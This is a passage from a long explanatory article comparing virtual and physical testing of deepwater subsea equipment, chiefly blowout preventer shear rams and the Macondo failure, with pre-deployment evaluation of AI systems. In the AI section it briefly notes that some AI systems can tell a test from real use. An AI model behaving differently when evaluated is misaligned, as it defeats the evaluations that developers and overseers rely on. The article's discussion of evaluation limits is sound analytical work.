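# Virtual testing of deepwater subsea systems as a model for evaluating AI before deployment

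## Subsea equipment, AI systems and how each is tested before use

Virtual testing means testing equipment or its control software with a computer model in place of some or all of the equipment or its surroundings. Offshore engineers use it for machinery that will spend decades on the deep seabed, where repairs are slow and costly and nobody can rehearse a serious accident in full. Developers of artificial intelligence have a related difficulty, because they want to know how a chatbot or software agent will behave with real users, files and money before they release it.

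### From the platform to the wellhead

Deepwater and ultra-deepwater work takes place in water 300 to 3,050 metres deep or more, according to *The Defining Series* (2016), an introduction by the oilfield services company SLB. Water at the seafloor can be close to 2°C. At 3,000 metres, the pressure is about 300 bar, or some 300 times atmospheric pressure. Most wells at these depths have their valves and controls on the seafloor, and crews operate them remotely from a platform, a ship or the shore.

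The hydraulic power unit is the part nearest the crew. It holds control fluid in a tank, filters it and pumps it up to working pressure. A bank of accumulators, which are bottles of pressurised fluid, keeps a reserve so that several valves can move without the supply pressure dropping. An electrical power unit and the master control station are close by. The master control station is the computer operators use to see readings from the seabed and send commands. The umbilical connects all of this to the equipment below. It is a flexible bundle of hydraulic lines, power cables, optical fibres and chemical hoses inside an armoured sheath.

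Each well ends at the seabed in a wellhead, the structural foundation of the well. Once the well is producing, a subsea tree sits on top of the wellhead. The tree is an assembly of valves that regulates the flow of oil and gas and can shut the well in. The subsea control module is attached to the tree. It is a sealed housing that contains two sets of electronics, one backing up the other, and a row of small electrically operated valves called directional control valves.

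Mehdizadeh (2024), in *Subsea Controls System*, a course for the Society for Underwater Technology, describes the basic purpose of this arrangement as opening and closing valves. A command travels down the umbilical as a signal. The electronics in the control module select the right directional control valve and send it an electrical pulse. That small valve lets fluid from the shared supply line into the actuator of a much larger valve on the tree, where the pressure drives a piston against a spring and opens the large valve. To close it, the directional control valve vents the fluid and the spring pushes the large valve shut. The directional control valve stays latched only while supply pressure holds it, so losing the hydraulic supply also closes the large valve, which engineers therefore call fail-safe closed.

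During drilling, a different and much bigger machine, the blowout preventer (BOP), sits on the wellhead. It is a stack of valves and rams designed to seal a well that starts to flow out of control. The National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes the BOP that the rig Deepwater Horizon was using when the Macondo well blew out in 2010. It stood 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons. Its upper half held two annular preventers, doughnut-shaped rubber seals with steel backing that squeeze around pipe of various diameters and close the ring-shaped gap outside it. They do not stop flow up the inside of the pipe.

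Five rams sat below them, each a pair of steel blocks that hydraulic pistons could drive together across the bore. The top one was the blind shear ram, whose two blades passed each other like scissors to cut the drill pipe and then seal the whole opening. It was the last resort because only it could both cut the pipe and close the well. The casing shear ram below it could cut thicker pipe but could not seal. The lowest three were pipe rams, which were sturdier than the annular preventers but could close on only a narrow range of pipe diameters. Two control pods, one blue and one yellow, took commands from the rig by cable. Eight 80-gallon accumulators on the stack held enough pressurised fluid to move the rams if the hydraulic line from the rig failed.

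### The ordinary sequence of tests

Manufacturers test this equipment on land in stages, from small parts to whole assemblies. They start with component qualification, in which engineers establish that a design works under its specified conditions, usually by subjecting a sample unit to harsh conditions. *A Deep-Sea Environment Simulated Test System for Subsea Control Modules, Part A* (2024), from Harbin Engineering University and several partners, describes a typical routine for a control module's electronics: ten swings between −18°C and 70°C, then 48 hours at each extreme, with full functional checks along the way. Industry standards do not cover the qualification of every component consistently, so operators also rely on their own specifications and engineering judgment, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Method aids execution, improves subsea equipment reliability* explains.

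The subsea industry has long argued over how widely one qualification result should apply. Operators used to accept a test of a 2-inch valve as enough evidence for a 5-inch valve of the same design. By 2015 they wanted every type and size tested, according to Scottish Enterprise's *Hyperbaric & Wider Subsea Testing Market Assessment* (2015), which drew on interviews across the industry. A component that might once have gone through 200 operating cycles was now likely to go through as many as 600.

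Qualification also includes a pressure-chamber test. Technicians lock the equipment in a steel vessel, fill it with water and raise the pressure, normally to 1.1 times what the equipment will meet in service. The Harbin procedure for a control module is to hold that pressure for two hours while the module runs through its functions. When the Harbin team tested a module for the Bohai Sea, off northern China, they held it for six hours at an initial 23.1 bar, and no seal leaked. That pressure corresponds to about 230 metres of seawater, or 210 metres without the 10 per cent margin. The result is good evidence of how the module would perform on the seabed at that depth, but almost no evidence of how it would perform at 3,000 metres.

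The factory acceptance test comes next and applies to the units a customer will receive. It shows the customer that the equipment meets the specification and the contract before it leaves the supplier. Technicians flush and pressurise the hydraulic circuits, work the valves, and check that a remotely operated underwater vehicle can grip the fittings. A control module cannot do much by itself, so the Harbin rig connects a real module to devices that simulate the rest of the installation. One device reproduces the hydraulic behaviour of 1 to 30 kilometres of umbilical, another generates the signals of pressure and temperature sensors, and a third replaces the master control station. In one check, the engineers opened a production valve at a supply pressure of 350 bar, confirmed that it stayed open, and then lowered the supply pressure until the valve closed by itself at 70 bar.

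Parts that pass their own tests may still not fit together, particularly when they come from different suppliers. The system integration test checks for this. OilfieldWiki's *Testing Costs* describes engineers lowering the tree onto the wellhead equipment to see whether it lands properly, and measuring how far out of line a connecting pipe can be and still fit.

Commissioning takes place offshore. The Society for Underwater Technology's *Pre-Commissioning and Commissioning Fundamentals* (2019) separates it from the preparatory work of installation and defines it as including checks of functionality "that cannot be undertaken prior to production". Some functions therefore stay unproven until oil or gas is flowing. During commissioning, some operators also record each valve's "signature", the pattern of pressure and flow as it moves, as a baseline for comparison years later.

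### Language models, agents and evaluation before release

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on examples, rather than by following behaviour that programmers wrote out as instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of data, using an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, wherever its output is wrong. They then refine it with further training, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The finished model goes into a larger product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters.

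A subsea engineer can work out from a drawing which spring closes which valve. Nobody can yet do the equivalent with a language model, because even its developers understand its inner workings poorly, so they depend more heavily on testing.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and take one step after another toward a goal that a person has set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition and instead places systems on a spectrum according to qualities such as autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a meeting of more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, stresses planning over many steps and action "with little to no human oversight". This matters for testing because an agent can delete a file or make a payment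 by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is text that a person may or may not act on.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI system before release to learn how it will behave in use. Some evaluations measure ability, and others measure inclination, meaning what the system tends to do when it has several options. In 2025, for example, several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. They could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help, so they added safeguards before releasing the models.

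The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be afterwards. Test scores often overstate how well a system will handle messy practical work, and tests can also miss a dangerous ability that later appears in use.

### Testing the system and testing the simulation

A small virtual test from the trade magazine E&P illustrates the remaining terms. It simulates a hydraulic power unit, a 600-metre umbilical, a control module and two gate valves at a depth of 500 metres, entirely in software. When the simulated power unit releases the pressure, as in an emergency shutdown, the open valve takes about 159 seconds to close completely. Another run tests whether opening one valve could make the other close without a command. Opening a valve draws fluid from the shared line, which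 lowers the pressure across the other valve's piston. That valve would begin to close at 61 bar, but in the simulation the pressure falls only to 71 bar, so the design passes.

Engineers can judge how far to trust the simulated time of 159 seconds through verification and validation. Verification means checking that the simulation solves its equations correctly, so that 159 seconds is what the equations for fluid, hose and spring imply and not the result of a programming error. Validation means checking that the simulation agrees with measurements of the real equipment closely enough for its intended use, which requires someone to bleed the pressure from a real umbilical and time a real valve. The acceptable error depends on the decision. An error of ten seconds would hardly matter to an engineer choosing between two hose diameters, but it would matter a great deal if the rules allowed 165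 seconds for a shutdown.

Fidelity is how closely a simulated environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the result. Hoses swell under pressure and hold extra fluid, which slows the release of pressure from the line, so a model of an emergency shutdown has to include the swelling but doesn't need a lifelike picture of the seabed. The validity range of a model is the set of conditions within which someone has shown it to be accurate enough. A model checked only against measurements from 600 metres of hose will still produce a result for 30 kilometres of steel tube, but an engineer has no grounds yet to trust that result.

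The terms "verification" and "validation" can apply either to a product or to a simulation that replaces the product or its surroundings during testing, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* applies them to the product, using verification for the question "did I build the system right?" and validation for "did I build the right system?". The word "model" adds to the confusion because offshore engineers usually use it to mean the simulation, while AI developers use it to mean the thing being tested.

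Even in a simple measurement, the result depends on the simulator as well as the equipment being tested. During the Harbin tests, the sensor simulator sent the module a current of 12 milliamperes, and the chilled electronics reported values between 11.98 and 12.03. The engineers counted this as a success for the module, which was correct if the simulator was really putting out 12. If the reading had been 14, either device could have been at fault. AI developers face the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Suppose that an agent in a simulated office sends a confidential letter to the wrong person. The agent may have been careless, or the simulated address book may have contained an entry that no real office would have. A clean result is also ambiguous, because the test may never have included a situation in which such a mistake was easy to make.

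A test in a substitute environment supports conclusions about the real one if it reproduces the conditions that matter. For the Bohai module, much of this is easy to establish. Water pressure is the main threat to a seal, the chamber supplies real water at real pressure, and the depth of the site is known. The weak point is time, since the test lasted six hours and a control module has a design life of about 20 years. For an AI system, it is uncertain which conditions matter. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluators record the system's version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success, along with the assumptions they use to infer risk from the behaviour they observed. Those assumptions connect test results to real use, as depth and pressure do for the seal, but they are much harder to check, especially because some AI systems can distinguish a test from real use.

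## What full-scale tests of subsea equipment cannot reproduce

Offshore engineers turned to simulation partly because no test site could reproduce some of the most important conditions. The clearest case is the blind shear ram, the BOP's last resort when a well is out of control. Engineers can close a real ram on real pipe in a workshop, but as of 2015 the industry had never run that test with fluid flowing through the bore.

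### Cutting pipe in a workshop

The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated US offshore drilling, commissioned WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002) to find out whether rigs could cut their own drill pipe in the most demanding conditions they might meet. The study covered 14 recently upgraded rigs, and the owners of seven had not run a shear test.

In the industry's test procedure, technicians stood the BOP on a test stump, lowered about four feet of drill pipe into it and closed the rams in one stroke. The hydraulic pressure behind the pistons climbed until the pipe broke, and a sudden change on the recorder marked the shearing pressure. The pressure in the bore was zero during the cut. Only afterwards did the technicians raise the pressure below the closed rams, first to 200 or 300 pounds per square inch (psi) and then to the BOP's full rating, to check for leaks.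 For the larger BOPs, the standard required 5-inch pipe weighing 19.5 pounds per foot, although some deepwater drilling programmes used 6⅝-inch pipe weighing more than twice as much per foot.

Five of the seven BOPs cut the pipe and sealed. WEST then calculated the pressure needed to make the same cut on the seabed, where the tall column of drilling mud above the BOP tends to push the rams open. The hydraulic fluid in the supply line only partly offsets this, so the rams would need extra pressure, as much as 500 psi in these cases. A kick, an inflow of oil or gas into the well, adds to the load. WEST estimated that heavy mud and a 500 psi kick together could raise the shearing pressure by 20 per cent or more.

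Of the six BOPs with full data, four passed at the surface, but only three passed after the correction for water depth. A seventh also passed at the surface, but WEST could not correct its result because it had no record of the shearing pressure. Seven rigs whose owners chose to test are a poor sample of a whole fleet. The one reversal still matters, because it means that a ram can pass at the surface and be too weak for its working depth. WEST calculated that result without lowering the ram into the sea, so even this assessment was part physical test and part model.

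The models of the time were not good enough to replace the test. WEST's follow-up study examined the usual formula for the force needed to shear a pipe. BSEE's *Evaluation of Sheer Ram Capabilities*, a summary from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now regulates US offshore drilling, gives it as:

F = 0.577 × S × A

Here F is the force, S is the yield strength of the steel (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) and A is the cross-sectional area of the pipe wall. The factor 0.577 converts strength in tension into strength in shear. For steel with a yield strength of 135,000 psi and a cross-section of 6 square inches, the formula gives about 467,000 pounds.

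WEST Engineering Services compared the formula with data from three ram manufacturers and found that it did not consistently predict the highest forces. One probable reason is that the formula omits ductility, steel's ability to stretch before it breaks. In a 2002 comparison, two pipes had the same specifications, but the newer one took almost 2,000 psi more to shear. WEST concluded that only testing could show for certain whether a given ram would cut a given pipe.

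### The loads at Macondo

When the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, the drill pipe inside the blowout preventer (BOP) was compressed, a condition that workshop tests had left out. Drill pipe normally hangs from the rig, and its own weight keeps it taut, so the two ends pull apart when the BOP's blades cut it. Compressed pipe takes more force to cut because its ends press on the blades, and the pieces can jam the rams before they seal.

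The National Academies found that the ram failed on a 5½-inch pipe, well below its rated limit. The pipe had buckled against the side of the bore, where the blades did not reach, and a crushed piece of it held the rams apart. DNV, the risk management company that examined the recovered BOP, calculated that buckling the pipe this way took more than 113,000 pounds of compression, and suspected that the flowing well had pushed the pipe up from below. The Academies doubted the fluid mechanics of that explanation and thought it more plausible that the pipe above the BOP, weighing about 135,000 pounds in the surrounding fluid, had pressed down once the rig no longer held it up.

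The Academies say the usual shear test cuts pipe in tension, whereas the standard that WEST reproduces specifies a cut "without tension". The difference is small in practice, because a four-foot sample hanging in the bore bears little load beyond its own weight. Either way, nothing compresses the pipe, and the lower piece can fall out of the way.

Before the accident, US rules required regular BOP tests. They did not require tests at seabed pressure, or with the pipe loads of a flowing well, where the fluid might carry rock, sand and cement. Nobody ran either kind of test. The Academies thought a perfect ram would probably not have prevented the first explosions, because oil and gas had already passed the BOP and were rising towards the rig. It might have kept the rig from sinking and reduced the spill.

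Service records were a poor substitute for the missing tests. In a 2009 study, DNV put the reliability of BOPs at 99 per cent, calculated from hours of downtime as a share of hours installed. That figure measures how often a BOP is out of order, but has little bearing on whether the blades will cut buckled pipe, because crews rarely need them to. In the same study, DNV predicted that a BOP with two blind shear rams would seal the well almost 70 per cent of the time.

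### Looking for a place to test a flowing well

After Macondo, BSEE hired the engineering consultancy Wood Group Kenny to find out where in the United States it was possible to test a shear ram with fluid flowing through it. *Evaluate Oil and Gas Industry's Ability to Perform BOP Shearing Tests* (2015) used the Macondo blowout as its benchmark, with about 60,000 barrels of oil a day flowing from a reservoir at about 10,000 psi (690 bar). Both numbers are estimates. A government team that took pressure readings after crews had capped the well estimated the flow at 53,000 barrels a day, give or take 10 per cent. A US Geological Survey simulation had it declining from 63,600 to 52,600 barrels a day over 86 days.

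The consultants found five facilities willing to attempt the test. All would have needed modifications and extra equipment, and none had cut pipe in flowing fluid before.

| Facility | Highest flow (barrels a day) | Highest pressure (psi) |
|---|---|---|
| Macondo blowout, for comparison | about 60,000 | about 10,000 |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory, Ultra-deep Drilling Simulator | about 70 | 20,000 |
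| National Energy Technology Laboratory, high-pressure test room | above 70, depending on the pumps bought | 10,000 |
| Pennsylvania State University, Deep Ocean Test Facility | about 17,000 with a new pump | 12,000 |
| Pennsylvania State University, Garfield Thomas Water Tunnel (6-inch) | 60,000 | 125 |
| University of Oklahoma, Well Construction Technology Center | 8,640 | 5,000 |

The two rooms at the National Energy Technology Laboratory could reach the required pressure, but only with a scale model whose bore was about a sixth as wide as Macondo's, and with water or mud in place of oil and gas. The Deep Ocean Test Facility has a steel tank 27 feet long and 10 feet across, where staff had already operated blowout preventers at a pressure equivalent to 10,000 feet of water, but it could supply less than a third of the required flow. The water tunnel could supply all of the flow, but at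 only roughly one-eightieth of the pressure. The Oklahoma site could not supply enough pressure or flow.

High flow and high pressure are hard to provide together because the power a pump needs is proportional to their product. Delivering 60,000 barrels a day against 10,000 psi would take roughly 10,000 horsepower, and the 6-inch water tunnel has a 25-horsepower motor. Price was a smaller obstacle at the existing sites. A week in the Deep Ocean tank would have cost about $75,000, and converting one of the National Energy Technology Laboratory's rooms would have cost between $0.55 million and $1.67 million, excluding the BOP, but either option would have reproduced the blowout only partially.

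Safety was another obstacle, because a more realistic test of a blowout also recreates more of its hazards. Wood Group Kenny could find no earlier study of the question, and gives as one probable reason the danger to people from fluid at such flows and pressures.

The manufacturers answered that shear rams are not meant for flowing wells. They designed and tested the rams to withstand high pressure, and they stressed that a blowout preventer is meant to prevent a blowout, not to stop one in progress. Normally, the crew pumps mud into the well, closes an annular preventer around the pipe, and then closes one or more pipe rams. It closes the shear ram last, when the fluid around the pipe should be still. The shear ram would meet fast-moving fluid only if the annular preventers and pipe rams all failed, and a blowout preventer has several of each.

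Macondo exposes a weakness in that argument. According to the National Academies, the pipe rams sealed the outside of the pipe, but the well kept flowing up the inside, where the crew had not closed the safety valve at the top. The pipe rams had therefore done what the manufacturers' argument requires, but the shear ram still closed on a flowing well. Oil and gas then escaped through the partly cut pipe and eroded the ram and the BOP around it.

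One manufacturer made a better objection, that a single test under flow would prove little. Flow rate, pressure, temperature, type of fluid, position of the pipe and load on the pipe all vary from one blowout to another, and each can change the outcome. Testing every combination of just three values for each would take 729 tests, or 14 years at one a week. Engineers could run fewer tests by choosing the combinations well, but the series would still be long and expensive. Wood Group Kenny proposed running tests at reduced scale, using the measurements to build and check a computer model of a ram closing on a flowing well, and varying the conditions in the model.

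### The cost of retrieval and of overdesign

An operator could in principle also test a shear ram on the seabed, where it will work. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the independent third party requirements for BOP systems* and the sections after it require an operator whose shear ram has cut pipe to retrieve the BOP stack, inspect it and pressure-test it in full. An independent third party must then certify that the BOP is fit to return to service. For a BOP the size of the one at Macondo, each trial cut would mean hoisting about 400 tons to the surface. An engineer can repeat a simulated cut with one condition changed and has no equipment to retrieve.

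Engineers who cannot tell how a system will behave usually make it bigger or stronger than it needs to be. *Simulating Perdidos transient engineering*, by Parthasarathy, Nelson and Littell, gives this as a reason for simulating Shell's Perdido field in the Gulf of Mexico, where the platform floats in 7,817 feet (about 2,380 metres) of water. The field had a new layout, in which oil and gas flow into five caissons, hollow shafts driven into the seabed beneath the platform. There the gas separates from the liquid and rises by itself, while electric pumps lift the liquid.

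Some of Perdido's operating procedures would be very hard to rehearse at full size. If one of the pumps fails, liquid can flood the pipe that normally carries gas up from its caisson. Operators can then override the valves so that the pump in a neighbouring caisson draws the liquid down. When the valves open, one side holds a tall column of liquid and the other holds only gas, so gravity drives the liquid across, as in an unbalanced U-shaped tube. A physical rehearsal would need two connected pipes more than two kilometres high. The simulator, running on a laptop, calculated such events 20 times faster than they would happen.

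Engineers began using the simulator in early 2009 to check operating procedures. One procedure sweeps a long flowline with cold oil after a shutdown to clear out gas and water before they form hydrates, ice-like solids that block pipes. The engineers tried different timings and flow rates to find a sweep that would not shock the pumps and trip the system. Operators trained on the simulator before the field started up, and engineers used it to look for faults in the control software while they were still cheap to fix.

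Parthasarathy and colleagues worked for Shell and for MSi Kenny, the company that built the simulator, so their praise for it needs some caution. They say it prevented overdesign but do not say how much this saved, and they publish no comparison between its predictions and the field's later behaviour. Their account is good evidence of why an operator wanted a simulator, but weaker evidence of how accurate this one was.

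### The case for physical proof

The National Academies drew almost the opposite lesson from Macondo and wanted regulation to require that a BOP's reliability in an emergency "be empirically demonstrated by impartial testing under the most demanding conditions". The recent history of shear rams supports them. The standard formula had missed the highest shearing forces, and the blades at Macondo did not span the bore, which suggests that the designers had not considered pipe lying off centre. A simulation by the same designers might well have assumed centred pipe, whereas a test with real pipe can reveal a problem that nobody thought to include.

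It can do so only if the test allows the problem to occur, and the workshop tests did not. Pipe that hangs freely will not buckle in either a physical test or a simulation. The Academies demanded empirical proof, but their formal recommendation was more flexible and allowed operators to demonstrate a BOP's performance "by test or other means". The facilities that Wood Group Kenny surveyed three years later show why some such allowance was necessary.

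US regulators have since moved the physical tests closer to service conditions. Before an operator uses a BOP, an independent third party must verify a test showing that it will cut the drill pipe intended for that well. The Code of Federal Regulations requires testing at the outermost edges of the blades, where they failed to cut the Macondo pipe. After the cut, the ram must stay closed while its seal holds the BOP's full rated pressure for five minutes. The operator must also submit calculated shearing and sealing pressures for every pipe in the programme, corrected for the highest pressure expected at the wellhead. WEST made a similar correction in 2002. A subsea BOP now needs two shear rams, at least one of which can seal, and a means of moving the whole pipe within reach of the blades.

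The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the BOP system testing requirements* requires crews to pressure-test the BOP on the seabed within 30 days of its last test on deck. While it is there, they must also trip the deadman system, which closes the shear rams automatically if both the hydraulic supply and the control signals fail, and confirm that the rams have closed. This is a full-scale test of real equipment at its working depth. The crew must first make sure that the well is secure and, if oil or gas has been present, that barriers isolate it from the wellhead. These precautions make the test acceptable, but they also mean that nothing is flowing from the well when the rams close.

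The rules have changed repeatedly since the accident. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* traces them from a consolidated rule in 2016 through revisions in 2019 and 2023. In February 2026 BSEE proposed to relax some of the paperwork, for example by giving operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a BOP failure. The 90-day limit was still in force in August 2026. A separate BSEE measure, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), updated the industry standards that the regulations adopt but did not change the list of required BOP tests.

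In 2015 Wood Group Kenny asked the regulator to clarify whether shear rams must work in a flowing well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components* requires a BOP to close and seal without losing speed or integrity because of the "corrosiveness, volume, and abrasiveness" of any fluid it may encounter. That wording seems to cover a blowout, although it does not mention flow. None of the tests the rules prescribe takes place in a flowing well, so an operator who wants evidence that the rams would work in one has to use calculation or simulation.

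## Simulating the physical equipment

A shear ram closes if enough pressurised fluid reaches its pistons and the pistons push harder than the pipe and the well push back. Engineers calculate both the fluid supply and these forces. They can make a first estimate of the fluid supply with one line of arithmetic, but one research team's most complete model of a ram closing on a flowing well would have taken 18 years to run.

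### Fluid from an accumulator bottle

An accumulator bottle holds nitrogen on one side of a flexible bladder and control fluid on the other. The crew first fills it with nitrogen alone, to a precharge pressure P0, so the gas occupies the whole volume V0. Pumps then force fluid in, compressing the gas to the system's full pressure, Pmax. When a valve opens, the gas expands and pushes the fluid out until the pressure drops to Pmin, the lowest pressure at which the equipment still works.

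For an ideal gas at constant temperature, pressure times volume stays the same. The gas therefore occupies P0V0/Pmax when the bottle is fully charged and P0V0/Pmin when it is spent. The bottle itself does not change size, so the fluid that has left it equals the growth of the gas:

delivered fluid = V0 × P0 × (1/Pmin − 1/Pmax)

Suppose that at the surface the precharge pressure is 200 bar, the minimum is 207 bar and the maximum is 345 bar. The bottle then delivers 200 × (1/207 − 1/345), or about 39 per cent, of its volume.

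At a depth of 3,000 metres, the sea adds about 300 bar of pressure. The fluid has to move the equipment against that pressure, so the minimum and maximum pressures both rise by 300 bar, and the crew has to raise the precharge to match. With a precharge of 500 bar, a minimum of 507 bar and a maximum of 645 bar, the same bottle delivers about 21 per cent of its volume. Under these assumptions, eight 80-gallon bottles, the number and size on the Deepwater Horizon's BOP, would supply about 247 gallons at the surface and about 135 gallons at 3,000 metres.

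The working range is 138 bar in both cases. A drop of that size lowers the gas pressure by 40 per cent at the surface but by only 21 per cent at 3,000 metres, so the gas expands much less at depth. A bottle sent down with its surface precharge of 200 bar unadjusted would perform even worse, delivering only 8 per cent.

The loss is smaller in shallower water. *Accumulator Capacity*, an online worked example for drilling crews, uses a depth of 1,500 feet (457 metres) and adds 668 psi to each pressure for the column of control fluid above the bottle. With its pressures, the formula gives a usable fluid volume of 50 per cent of the bottle's capacity at the surface and 44 per cent on the seabed.

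The formula errs on the optimistic side in deep water because nitrogen stops behaving like an ideal gas. Its molecules take up room themselves, and at several hundred bar that room is a large part of the total, so the gas resists further squeezing and has less expansion to give back. Engineers correct for this with a compressibility factor, Z, which is 1 for an ideal gas:

delivered fluid = V0 × (P0/Z0) × (Zmin/Pmin − Zmax/Pmax)

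For nitrogen at room temperature, the compressibility factor Z is roughly 1.36 at 500 bar, 1.37 at 507 bar and 1.53 at 645 bar. Using these values reduces the calculated delivery at 3,000 metres from 21 per cent to about 12 per cent. *The deep water gas charged accumulator and its possible replacements* discusses replacing nitrogen with springs or heavy weights because water pressure would not weaken them in the same way.

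A bottle also delivers less when it empties quickly, because expanding gas cools and cold gas exerts less pressure. Heat from the surroundings offsets the cooling if the bottle empties slowly, but the industry standard requires a subsea ram to close within 45 seconds. In the extreme case where no heat gets in, an ideal gas keeps P × V^1.4 constant instead of P × V. The surface bottle then delivers 26 per cent of its volume instead of 39, and its gas cools by about 40°C. At 3,000 metres, the ideal-gas figure drops from 21 to 15 per cent, before any correction for Z.

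This cooling also occurred in practice. Oil & Gas Journal's *Shear Ram Use Affected by Accumulator Size* describes a loss of pressure in BOP systems that several manufacturers could not explain. The investigators suspected the nitrogen, because it expands each time the BOP moves, and their calculations predicted a significant drop in temperature. They then set up a 189-gallon accumulator system with an annular preventer and a pipe ram, and put pressure and temperature gauges on the first, middle and last bottles.

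### A control line in segments

An accumulator at the surface also has to push its fluid through a long, narrow line. A pressure change at the top takes time to reach the bottom because the fluid has inertia and rubs against the wall, and a flexible hose swells as the pressure rises. The accumulator formula doesn't include time, so it leaves out this delay, which is a large part of how a control line behaves.

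A model that treated the whole line as one container would miss the delay, because the pressure would be the same everywhere at once. Engineers therefore split the line into short segments and calculate the flow and pressure in each. E&P describes this method in words. In standard notation, each segment has one equation for flow and one for pressure:

(ρL/A) × dQᵢ/dt = pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁ + ρgh − RQᵢ

C × dpᵢ/dt = Qᵢ₋₁ − Qᵢ

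In the flow equation, pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁ are the pressures at the two ends of a segment, and Qᵢ is the flow between them. The segment has length L, cross-section A and a drop in height h; ρ is the fluid's density and g is gravitational acceleration. The flow speeds up if the pressure difference and the weight of the fluid together exceed the friction, RQᵢ. For smooth, slow flow, R is proportional to 1/d⁴, where d is the inside diameter, so doubling the diameter divides R by 16. Fast, turbulent flow needs a different friction term.

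In the pressure equation, the pressure in a segment rises if more fluid enters than leaves. How quickly it rises depends on C, the extra volume of fluid the segment can take for each unit of pressure. C is small for a steel tube and larger for a flexible hose.

The computer applies both equations to every segment over a very short time step, then repeats the calculation with the new values. When the supply valve at the top opens, the first segment fills and its pressure rises. That pressure accelerates fluid into the second segment, and so on down the line.

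E&P's 600-metre umbilical, the source of the 159-second shutdown described earlier, has a supply hose that holds about 43 litres and has an inside diameter of ⅜ inch (about 10 millimetres). At the equipment's depth of 500 metres, the weight of the fluid produces about 52 bar before the pumps add any pressure. The supply valve on deck opens one second into the run, and the whole line is at full pressure by five seconds.

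Opening a gate valve takes much longer, about 50 seconds, because fluid has to flow down the hose and fill the actuator. Meanwhile, the pressure in the shared line drops, and the engineers check two margins. The first is the 10 bar margin, described earlier, that keeps the neighbouring valve open. The second is for the directional control valves, which in this model stay latched only while the supply line is at least 60 bar above the return line. The simulated difference falls to 69 bar. If it fell below 60, the control valves would reset and vent the actuators, and a production valve could close even though the pressure on its piston had been high enough to keep it open.

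If either margin were too small, the usual remedies would be a wider supply line or an accumulator on the seabed. Both also change how quickly the system shuts down, because the fluid has to return up the same hose. More valves or a seabed accumulator would add fluid to bleed, so the shutdown would take longer than 159 seconds. A hose that swells easily can partly replace a seabed accumulator, but it also slows the shutdown.

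The E&P article demonstrates a commercial package, SimulationX, and its library of ready-made subsea parts. It claims high accuracy for the time delays but includes no measurements from a real umbilical, and it presents its results only as examples. It shows how an engineer uses such a model but is not evidence that a real valve would close in 159 seconds.

### A model of the cut

Finite element analysis can calculate how much force the ram needs once the fluid arrives. Unlike the shearing formula in the previous section, it can account for the shape of the blades and the ductility of the steel. The software divides the pipe into small blocks and moves the blades forward by a tiny step. It then calculates how far each block deforms and how hard it pulls on its neighbours. Blocks that stretch beyond their limit fail, and the crack spreads from there.

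The consultancy MCS Kenny built a model of this kind for BSEE's *Assessment of BOP Stack Sequencing and Shear Ram Design* (2013) and checked it against two physical tests. In both, a 13⅝-inch BOP sheared 3½-inch drill pipe with nothing flowing. The cuts took 280,000 and 313,600 pounds of force, a 12 per cent difference between tests that were meant to be identical. MCS Kenny then simulated pipe that was off centre, compressed or buckled, the conditions that mattered at Macondo.

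The weak part of the model was its description of the steel. MCS Kenny had no suitable data on how drill pipe steel fails, so it used some data from a steel that yields at about 43,500 psi, less than a third of the pipe's strength, and some from aluminium.

Green, Mueschke and colleagues (2017) give these details in *Subsea BOP Stack Shear/Seal Capability Modeling Tool* and replaced that description with their own. They worked at the Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, and BSEE hired them to develop a way of calculating the forces on a ram as it closes on a flowing well. According to BSEE's online record of the project, also titled *Subsea BOP Stack Shear/Seal Capability Modeling Tool*, the regulator wanted a uniform method of checking shear rams, and the contract was worth $470,816.

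Green and colleagues used the Johnson-Cook model, a standard formula for metal under violent deformation:

Y = (A + B × εⁿ) × (1 + C × ln r) × (1 − Tᵐ)

Y is the strength of the steel at a given moment. The first bracket raises Y as the steel's permanent strain, ε, grows. With the team's values (A = 149,400 psi, B = 108,800 psi and n = 0.55), steel that has stretched by 10 per cent has a strength of about 180,000 psi. The second bracket raises Y when the steel deforms quickly, where r is the strain rate relative to a slow reference rate. (This C is unrelated to the C of the control line.) The third lowers Y as the steel heats up, with T running from 0 at room temperature to 1 at the melting point. A companion equation, with five more constants, gives how far the steel can stretch before it breaks.

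Determining all ten constants properly takes 50 to 80 laboratory tests. The team had no such tests for this steel, so it combined published data, engineering judgment and MCS Kenny's shear tests. A typical value of C for a similar steel, 0.014, made the simulated force too high. Setting C to zero gave a force of 295,200 pounds, between the two measurements.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose C to produce it. The shape of the severed pipe is a better check, since nobody tuned the failure constants to match it. The simulated end was an oval of 4.44 by 1.76 inches and the real one measured 4.5 by 2.06, so the model made the long axis about 1 per cent too small and the short axis about 15 per cent too small. The comparison also covers only one size of pipe, whereas the main simulations used 6⅝-inch pipe with about four times as much steel in its cross-section.

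### Four ways to add the flow

The team's baseline was a severe blowout in which 100,000 barrels of oil a day flowed through an 18¾-inch blowout preventer at 11,000 psi. No test site can reproduce those conditions, so the team had no measured force to compare with its calculated force. Instead, it used four methods, which it called tiers, and checked how much the result changed as each method added more physics.

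Three forces resist each ram as it closes: the pipe's resistance to being cut, the well pressure pushing back on the rod that drives the ram, and the moving oil pressing on the ram's face. Finding the force of the oil requires computational fluid dynamics, which divides the oil into cells and calculates how it speeds up and changes direction around the rams.

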